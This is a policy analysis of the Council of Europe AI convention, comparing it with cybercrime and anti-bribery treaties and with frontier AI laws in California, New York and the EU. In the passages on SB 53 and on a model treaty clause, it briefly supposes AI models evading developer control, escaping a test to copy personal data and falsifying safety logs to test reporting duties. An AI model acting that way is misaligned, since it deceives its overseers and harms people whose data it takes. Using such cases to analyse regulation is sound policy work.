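The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had given more detail in February, when he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the convention into effect (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, uncorrected transcript, 2026). He attributed the delay to the amount of work involved. When a member asked how the government would extend the duties to all private companies, Narayan said that whether it would do so was "still an open question".

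The Joint Committee on Human Rights set out its conclusions in September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which describes British law on AI as "patchy and confused" and criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. It calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the committee wants the Bill to give full effect to the convention.

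The committee's proposals are much more exact than the treaty. According to Rijo, they include prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, due diligence duties for everyone in the supply chain, and a ban on developing very powerful systems that could cause widespread, very serious harm, for instance by evading human control. Britain could ratify the convention without enacting any of these proposals. The government had until 14 November to respond and had not done so by 17 November.

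In Britain, then, the flexibility that helped secure a signature has also given ministers a reason to leave the law largely as it is.

The United States signed the convention in the last months of the Biden administration, which a British peer pointed out as a limitation in March 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *European Convention on Human Rights*, 2025). The State Department had cited White House guidance on federal agencies' use of AI as evidence that American policy already matched the treaty. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the White House replaced the guidance that April. The new version still requires agencies to test high-impact systems and assess their effects, so federal practice may remain close to parts of the convention. However, the next administration can change these requirements because they rest on presidential policy.

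Canada signed a month after its proposed law on private companies' AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, three months after signing. The law promotes research and use, and companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but there are no fines. Both countries could probably present softer measures like these as "other appropriate measures" under the private-sector clause.

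### Breadth and depth

Political scientists describe what the negotiators faced as a trade-off between breadth, the number of states in an agreement, and depth. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) define depth as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that states may comply because most treaties require little of them, so high rates of compliance do not prove, as some of their colleagues had claimed, that treaties work without much enforcement. A deeper treaty gives its members more to gain from cheating and so needs stronger enforcement.

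A precise treaty can therefore be shallow, if it defines in great detail something that every member already does.

By this definition, the AI convention is shallow for at least two of its signatories. The EU already has stricter rules, and the British government says the treaty creates no new human rights obligations. The convention could be deeper for a signatory with little AI law of its own, because that signatory would need to introduce oversight bodies, risk management and a way for people to complain.

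A simplified example shows why adding members can make an agreement shallower. Suppose three states would accept at most 30, 20 and 5 days a year of outside inspection of their AI developers. As under Underdal's law, the least willing state sets the limit for a single common rule:

- With all three states, the rule is 5 days each, or 15 days in total.
- With only the two keener states, it is 20 days each, or 40 in total.

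Adding the third state has cut inspection by 25 days. In general, if *d*ᵢ is the most that state *i* will accept, a common rule is limited to min(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ), and a new member can lower that minimum but never raise it. To avoid this, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested in a later paper, *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), that the keenest states agree on a demanding rule first and admit others as they become willing to meet it.

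In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan objected that the trade-off depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If each may commit to a different level, the three states in the example can accept 30, 20 and 5 days, or 55 in total. The reluctant state adds 5 days without reducing what the others accept.

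The private-sector clause works roughly this way, since the American signature did not stop Norway and the EU from choosing the stricter option for companies. Gilligan's argument therefore weakens the claim that the negotiators had to give up depth to get broad membership.

Once a reluctant government could avoid applying the chapters to its companies, it had less reason to insist on weak ones, yet negotiators softened the duties on safety and on moratoria in the same final round. One possible reason is that the chapters still govern every Party's own use of AI, where the treaty gives Parties no such choice.

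The objection is weaker when what one state will accept depends on what the others accept. In the example, the first state might accept 30 days only if its rivals accept at least 20, because its companies compete with theirs. The third state accepts only 5, so the first would then lower its own offer. This dependence matters more for companies that sell the same AI model around the world than for, say, a government's decisions on housing benefit.

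### The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

The Council of Europe had already negotiated a binding technology treaty, the Convention on Cybercrime, with the United States, Canada and Japan. All three signed it when it opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. Nine of its articles define offences, including illegal access to computers, interception of data, damage to computer systems, and fraud.

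Article 2, on illegal access, requires each Party to make it a crime to access all or part of a computer system intentionally and "without right". A state may narrow the offence only in ways the article lists, such as requiring that the offender got past a security measure or meant to obtain data. A lawyer can check whether a country's criminal code complies with Article 2, which is impossible with a duty to promote reliability "as appropriate".

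Article 12 of the Budapest Convention also requires states to hold a company liable when someone in a leading position commits one of the offences for its benefit, or when poor supervision by such a person lets an employee do so. The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative, depending on the state's legal system, but the penalties must be effective and include fines.

So these three governments have accepted a treaty from the same organisation with binding, fairly exact rules on corporate liability. The comparison is limited because duties on AI developers would affect their main product. Few legitimate companies make money from hacking or computer fraud, so liability for those crimes threatens no large industry.

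When the negotiators of the Budapest Convention disagreed, they often kept the exact rule and let states make a specific exception. Article 42 lists the provisions to which a state may enter a reservation and allows no other reservations. The United States entered several, including one that lets it treat damage to data as an offence only if the harm is serious.

The disagreement over racist and xenophobic material online was too large for that. Several European governments wanted to criminalise such material, which would have conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech in the United States. The negotiators put the subject in a separate protocol, which opened for signature in 2003, and the main treaty kept its precise wording. Canada signed the protocol and the United States did not. The AI convention's drafters could also have put the bans of June 2022 in a protocol for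 willing states to adopt.

Secrecy does not explain why the cybercrime convention stayed precise and the AI Convention did not. The cybercrime committee also worked behind closed doors, and it published no draft until its nineteenth, in April 2000, after about three years of work.

The same treaty is vaguer about rights than about crimes. Article 15 requires "adequate protection of human rights and liberties" when police use the powers the treaty gives them, with safeguards such as independent supervision "as appropriate". The AI convention uses similar language, and the two treaties shared some negotiators. This suggests that the AI convention is general partly because of its subject. States agree more readily on what counts as hacking than on how each should restrain its own officials.

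The Budapest Convention had the same threshold for entry into force as the AI convention: five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. It reached that threshold in March 2004, almost 28 months after opening, with ratifications from Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. The AI convention is behind that pace, though not hopelessly. By late October 2026 it had been open for nearly 26 months and had one ratification, compared with four for the Budapest Convention at that stage.

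The larger countries took longer to ratify the Budapest Convention. The United States ratified in 2006, the United Kingdom in 2011, Japan in 2012 and Canada in 2015. The American government had told the Senate that it needed no new legislation, whereas Japan and Canada first had to change their laws. Exact duties can therefore delay ratification, but a government that has ratified has usually done something specific to comply. By early 2025 the convention had 76 Parties. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed the AI convention and may still ratify it after a similar delay, though the American government actively supported the Budapest Convention when it signed in 2001.

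### The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention

The second comparison, a convention against bribing foreign officials, concerns companies more directly. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, signed it in December 1997 along with several other states. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom all ratified it within about a year, and it entered into force in February 1999.

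Its central offence is intentionally offering, promising or giving an undue advantage to a foreign public official, directly or through someone else. The purpose must be to influence the official's conduct in order to win or keep international business or gain some other improper advantage. Article 2 makes companies liable too, in line with each state's legal principles. A country whose law does not recognise crimes by companies can use non-criminal penalties, including fines, as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

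The United States pushed for this treaty. Since 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act had prohibited American companies from bribing foreign officials, while some European governments let their companies deduct such bribes from their taxes. American businesses complained that they were losing contracts, and in 1988 Congress called on the president to negotiate an agreement with other OECD countries. The United States wanted this treaty to impose exact, binding duties on companies because it had already imposed such duties on its own.

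The entry-into-force rule followed the same logic. It required ratification by five of the ten largest exporters, and those five had to account for at least 60 per cent of the ten's combined exports, so a group of small countries could not bring the treaty into force. By contrast, the EU, San Marino, Andorra, Liechtenstein and Montenegro could supply the five ratifications the AI convention needs, although none of those four countries is home to a major AI company.

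The OECD convention also has much stronger checks on compliance. A working group of governments reviews each member in turn. Examiners from two other countries take part, and the process includes visits and published reports. The country under review cannot veto the findings.

An early test came in 2006, when Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The government cited national security. Article 5 forbids states to let economic interests or relations with another country influence such cases, but it does not mention security. The working group criticised the decision. Its reviews could not reopen the case, but they kept up pressure on Britain to modernise its bribery law, which it had put off doing for years. Domestic campaigners wanted a new law too, and in 2010 Parliament passed a Bribery Act that makes companies liable for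 failing to prevent bribery.

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention is precise, but politics still affects its enforcement. In February 2025 President Trump paused new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines. Other governments could at least compare these steps with the treaty's defined duty to prosecute bribery. Such a comparison would be much harder under the AI convention.

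### What made exact rules possible

| | AI convention | Budapest Convention | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Make listed computer offences crimes | Make bribery of foreign officials a crime |
| National law at the time | Few general AI laws; the EU's AI Act almost finished | Computer crime laws in many countries | A strict American law since 1977 |
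| Gain from other states' compliance | Mostly indirect | Evidence and suspects from abroad | Fairer competition for contracts |
| Room for differences | Broad qualifiers and a choice about companies | Listed options and reservations | Choice of penalty for companies |
| International checking | Meetings of governments | A committee of Parties that assesses selected articles | Peer reviews with published reports |

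Negotiators can write an exact rule more easily when some of their countries already have one. The United States had a computer crime statute from 1986 and Britain had one from 1990. In 1989 the Council of Europe had recommended that its members criminalize eight kinds of computer abuse, so the drafters of the Budapest Convention could start from a tested list. The AI negotiators had much less to copy. The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, one day before they reached agreement, and the United States had no comparable statute.

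A treaty that copies existing law may change very little in the countries that law came from. The Budapest Convention was precise, but the United States needed no new legislation to comply with it. Japan and Canada had to make more changes.

Both older treaties also gave governments a direct reason to care about each other's laws. In May 2000 the "ILOVEYOU" computer worm spread from the Philippines and damaged computers worldwide. Philippine prosecutors had to drop the case against the main suspect because their country had no law against what he was accused of doing. States often extradite a suspect only if the act is a crime in both countries, so a shared definition of hacking helps police. Much of what the AI convention protects gives governments no such direct reason. If one Party fails to give its residents a way to contest an automated decision, the residents of other Parties lose little.

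A narrow subject also helped those treaties stay precise. Bribing a foreign official is one kind of act, whatever the industry, and hacking a hospital is legally much like hacking a bank. The AI convention covers so many settings that an exact rule for one may be useless in another. The drafters could have written exact rules for a few practices inside the broad treaty, as the chair tried to do in June 2022, but each rule would have needed its own negotiation.

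The treaties differ most in how they deal with reluctant states. A government that departs from an offence in the Budapest Convention usually has to name the article and the exception in a public register. The AI convention permits only one reservation, for federal states, so most disagreements had to be handled in the text that applies to every Party. A government that wants to do little can rely on phrases in that text like "as appropriate" or "seek to ensure", and there is no record of which governments needed them.

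Because these two treaties were picked for their precision, they cannot prove that any of these conditions is enough. Both also had American support from the beginning, which may have mattered more than anything in their design. The United States supported them because it already had a domestic law in each case and stood to gain if other countries adopted something like it. In the AI negotiations, the EU was closer to that position, with its own law on the way, and the United States had to be persuaded.

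## How specific a floor for frontier AI developers could be

The cybercrime and bribery treaties show that governments can agree on exact duties for companies. The AI convention supports a gloomier forecast for frontier AI:

1. Much the same governments would negotiate a floor.
2. They would have much the same incentives. The United States would want to protect its AI companies, and the others would want its signature.
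3. With those governments and incentives, the convention became a set of general principles that each state can choose whether to apply to companies.
4. A floor would therefore become the same kind of text.

The convention supports this forecast better on whether a floor would reach companies than on how specific its duties would be. The American proposal of 2023 best explains the choice on companies, and the United States could make a similar one again. The general wording had more causes, including the breadth of human rights as a subject and the decision to write a framework convention, and neither of these need apply to a floor.

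### How far the comparison holds

The governments' positions have already shifted slightly. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States said it would ask the G20 to create no new bodies for governing AI. Canada, which had backed the US position on companies in 2024, signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

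A bigger difference is China, which took no part in the convention. A floor without China would leave out some frontier developers and give American companies a reason to object. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but this general statement commits China to nothing. If China did join, it and the United States, as rivals, would probably want wording exact enough for each to tell whether the other was complying. The Council of Europe's negotiators mostly did not need such exact wording.

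Rules for frontier AI developers would also be easier to write, because the subject is narrower and safety is easier to quantify than human rights. For example, "fifty deaths" means the same thing in every country, while "adequate transparency" may not. Negotiators could also now copy from existing laws.

Other differences would make agreement harder. Companies largely lost interest in the convention, but they would stay interested in a floor because it would be entirely about them. A private-sector clause like the convention's would also weaken a floor far more than it weakened the convention. It would leave almost nothing compulsory, because government bodies do not usually train frontier models.

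Security interests are stronger too. Governments want the most capable models for intelligence work and cyber defence, and a report about a dangerous model could reveal the model's capabilities. The convention dealt with security by letting states exclude whole activities. California's frontier AI law has narrower exceptions. It excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, lets companies redact published documents where national security requires it, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The last exception could become broad if federal agencies wrote contracts that conflicted with the law.

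### What California, New York and the EU have put in exact terms

California's September 2025 law, SB 53, applies to any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

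New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same two numbers and much of the same wording. The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold.

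| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Act |
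| Who decides which capabilities are too dangerous | The company, in a published framework | The company, in a published framework | The company assesses and mitigates the risks, under the Commission's supervision |
| Risks from internal use | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies | The same, but the regulator must agree to another schedule | Mostly outside the Act until the model is on the market |
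| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three laws are fairly exact about which companies they cover, and the two American laws are also exact about deadlines. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

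None of the laws specifies exactly how safe a model has to be. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The company sets those thresholds itself and breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, so it can reduce its obligations by promising less. The RAISE Act requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same subjects, which is slightly firmer but still leaves the standard to the company.

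Small differences in wording can matter as much as the numbers. Under SB 53, the 15 days start when a company discovers an incident, which might tempt it to investigate slowly. New York's deadline can also start when the company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. California lets a company choose its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, which works much like "as appropriate" in the convention, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the schedule.

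Exact definitions also leave things out. If AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and copied personal data from another company's platform, but nobody was hurt, SB 53 would probably not require a report. Its list of critical safety incidents covers only deaths, injuries, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A vague duty to "address risks" would cover the incident but would not specify what to do about it.

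Both American laws lost content before adoption, even though no foreign governments took part in the negotiations. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". In New York, the final text dropped compulsory outside audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines but kept the 72-hour deadline, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

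New York legislators dropped duties that would have let outsiders check a company and kept those specifying what it must file and when. Two related laws are limited evidence, but they suggest that governments negotiating a text could probably agree on a specific computing threshold, a list of incidents, deadlines and the documents companies must publish. Exact limits on dangerous capabilities would be much harder to agree on, since even these legislatures left them to the companies.

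A floor could take the least demanding number the laws set on each point: 10²⁶ operations in training, $500 million in revenue and 15 days to report an incident. California's and New York's laws already meet that floor. The EU would have to make the 15-day outer limit in its code binding, at least for the companies the floor covered.

### A precise clause after the convention's changes

A treaty clause using SB 53's numbers might look like this:

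> Each Party shall require any company that has trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, to report every critical safety incident to a public authority within 15 days of discovering it. Every three months, the company shall also send the authority a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. An independent committee shall examine each Party's enforcement every two years and publish its findings.

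SB 53 has no monitoring committee. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law, but a treaty has no attorney general, so the clause adds a committee modeled on GREVIO's expert monitoring.

Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that a model it is still testing has been falsifying the logs its safety staff rely on. Nobody designed the test to provoke this, and the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 defines this as a critical safety incident, so the company must report it by 16 March.

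For companies, the convention requires each Party to "address" the risk of such incidents, but lets it choose between applying the rule and taking "other appropriate measures". If the company's home state applies the rule, the deadline applies. If not, the state could rely on a voluntary code under which companies tell the government about incidents they consider serious. The government might then receive a report at any time, or not at all.

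If the rule also says "as appropriate", even a state that applies it can decide when companies have to report. The state could hardly exempt every incident, but it might decide that companies should investigate problems with unreleased models themselves rather than report them. That would be plausible, since most such problems are harmless.

A research exemption like the convention's then excludes this incident from the treaty, because the model is not yet available for use. The exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it would be hard to show that falsified logs on a company's own computers do so. The quarterly summaries would also no longer cover research on models not yet available for use.

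Finally, if self-reporting by governments replaced the committee, the home state could truthfully report after two years that it had received no notice of any critical safety incident. No independent body would have the task of finding out why.

After all four changes, the clause reads roughly as follows:

> Each Party shall address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It shall do so either by requiring these companies, as appropriate, to report such incidents within 15 days and to summarise their risk assessments every three months, or by taking other appropriate measures. This clause does not apply to research on models not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each Party shall report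 periodically on the measures it has taken.

A state could comply with this clause without any company ever filing a report, even though the clause still has all its thresholds and deadlines. It would seem precise to someone who looked only at those.

The changes do different amounts of damage when each is made on its own:

| Single change | Must the company report by 16 March? | What is left of the clause |
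|---|---|---|
| Choice on companies | Only if its home state chose to apply the rule | The full rule, but only in willing states |
| "As appropriate" | Probably, unless the state has a plausible reason to exempt tests | The numbers, with room for exceptions |
| Research exemption | Probably not | The full rule for models already in use |
| Self-reporting by governments | Yes | The full duty on companies, with no independent check on enforcement |

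The choice on companies does the most harm, because most frontier developers outside China are based in the same country. The research exemption does the next most, because it leaves out the period when a developer knows about a danger and the public does not, which is when a report would be most useful. New York's law has a much narrower exception, for academic research at accredited universities and for a public research consortium. A floor could copy that exception and still cover commercial research.

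### The American position at the end of 2026

President Trump set out the American view at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, calling AI "almost completely good" but saying its "bad elements" needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Bloomberg's story, published in Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation". Both versions rule out an international floor, but the second would still allow strict American rules.

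The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments for American companies. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI) on 29 September. The accord's four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which describes the approach as self-regulation.

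On 3 December the government's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

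American companies have promised outside audits, a requirement that New York removed from its law, but nobody can sue them for breaking the promise. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. For now, the accord is the kind of voluntary measure that a government could offer as "other appropriate measures" under a clause like the convention's.

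Congress is considering much more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
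- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

Sara Jacobs, whose office published the 2023 letter asking for open negotiations on the convention, is one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors. The draft also has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three with support from both parties. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also had bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted uniform national standards, including independent audits and incident reporting, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version would leave stronger state laws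 in place, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

None of these bills is law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the president can veto what they pass. A treaty in the constitutional sense would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, but a president can join some international agreements without that vote. Doing so is easier when American law already does what the agreement requires. A federal law on frontier AI would therefore make it easier for a later president to join an agreement that sets a floor, and it would give American negotiators a text they would want other countries to match.

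### Drafting devices that could protect exact wording

A technical annex would keep numbers such as 10²⁶ out of the main treaty, so that governments could update them without renegotiating the rest. Such numbers become outdated quickly, because a fixed threshold will miss equally capable models if developers learn to build them with less computing power. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered, but only the legislature can make the changes. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself.

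The June 2022 draft of the convention had an empty appendix, and any single Party could have blocked a revision. To avoid both mistakes, a floor would need a finished annex on the day it opened for signature and a way to change that annex by majority vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already controls, and the result binds every Party. An annex keeps a rule from going out of date, but it doesn't help if a powerful government never wanted the rule.

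Governments could instead sign a general treaty now and add exact duties in a later protocol. The protocol can stay precise because reluctant states do not have to join it, but the states that matter most may also stay out. This approach is also slow. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay for most of its measures "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI. The AI convention is not yet in force and has no protocol.

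A treaty among a small group of host states would suit frontier AI better than most subjects, because few countries have frontier developers. Agreement among the United States, China and two or three others would cover nearly all of those developers. The treaty could require ratification by the home states of companies that trained, say, 60 per cent of models above the threshold, so that it wouldn't take effect without the main host states. The anti-bribery convention used export shares in a similar way. But this rule would probably let the United States keep the treaty from ever taking effect.

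A group of countries without the United States could still reach American companies by regulating the models they sell in its markets, as the EU does. But it would have much less power over what those companies do in their American laboratories before a product exists.

Covering developers by default would revive the European Commission's opt-out model. The treaty could require a government that opts out to name the duty, explain why it cannot apply it, identify the law it will use instead, and renew the exception every two years. The Commission could not get agreement on an opt-out in 2024, so a version with more conditions would probably meet at least as much resistance. If the United States did opt out, most of the companies the floor was meant for would not be bound by it at home.

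The most promising approach is to recognize equivalent national law, and American state laws already include an example. California's emergency services office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" SB 53. A company that wants to use the federal rule must declare this, and breaking that rule then counts as breaking SB 53. The office must withdraw its approval if the federal rule no longer qualifies. New York also requires the company to send the state copies of its federal reports.

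In a treaty, this would let governments choose their own methods without the vagueness of "other appropriate measures", because their laws could be compared with a fixed standard. If the floor allowed 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would meet it, but a voluntary code with no deadline would not.

Someone would still have to make the comparison, and the United States opposes new international bodies. The Parties could make it themselves through peer review, as they do for bribery, without permanent inspectors.

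According to the law firm Davis Polk, there was not yet a federal standard for reporting AI incidents that New York could recognise. The United States would therefore have a more awkward problem, because the federal government would have to point to laws in California and New York to show that it met the floor. But a December 2025 executive order threatened lawsuits against states over AI laws the administration considered excessive, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

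Negotiators could combine recognition with an annex and coverage by default. The annex would hold the numbers, every frontier developer would be covered from the start, and a government could use its own law if it was at least as strict. This would protect the wording from most of what happened to the convention, but not from a government that refuses to sign.

### The sceptics and the optimists

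Two studies from 2026 give sceptics some support. One of them, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, finds that eight of the twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed the convention and that none of them took on an obligation specific to general-purpose AI by doing so. The convention's risk article covers AI systems in general, and its requirements do not depend on what a particular model can do. This description is fair, but it is not evidence that an attempt to write a frontier rule would fail, because nobody in Strasbourg seriously tried to write one.

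A treaty that binds only states can still reach companies, as the Budapest Convention did by specifying exactly what states' laws must contain. *Governance by Design* (2026), a study of how to govern large societies of AI agents, therefore goes too far in calling it a "crucial limitation" that the AI convention creates duties for states and not for agents, platforms or protocols. The study's other criticism, that the convention offers values without the institutions to realise them, applies more directly to a floor, since the United States is now asking other governments not to build such institutions.

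The best case for scepticism about a specific floor does not depend on either study. The president of the country with the most frontier developers opposes international regulation, and the floor would cover the subject on which the United States changed the convention most. Even legislatures that favour regulation, and have no treaty partners to satisfy, have not defined an unacceptable level of danger. A negotiated floor might therefore set precise paperwork requirements without defining that level.

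Optimists treat the convention as a first step. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents both it and the UN climate convention as examples of framework conventions. The study cites Maas and Villalobos, who warn that separate treaties on separate AI issues could fragment international law, and who recommend framework conventions instead. It also describes a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others for a "Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges" with nine possible protocols, on subjects including global risks and the sharing of benefits. The climate convention did lead to more detailed agreements, but they took years, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets.

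New York and California offer better evidence for optimism. New York legislators had passed their own frontier AI law, but the governor made her approval conditional on changes that brought it closer to California's. Legislators repealed the original text and adopted California's thresholds and its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost word for word, but kept a shorter deadline than California's and a regulator with power to make rules. The two governments thus agreed on exact duties for the same companies, and New York still went further on some points.

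That is roughly how a floor should work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that how California implements SB 53 will matter for AI governance around the world. If the law works, other governments will have a tested text to copy.

California and New York are not rivals in the way the United States and China are, and neither has its own army to equip with AI. The comparison also leaves out the hardest step, getting a national government to want the rule. Frontier developers now face specific duties in California and will soon face them in New York. If they come to believe those duties put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, they could press the federal government to seek a treaty, as American businesses did over bribery, or to override the state laws, which would be quicker.
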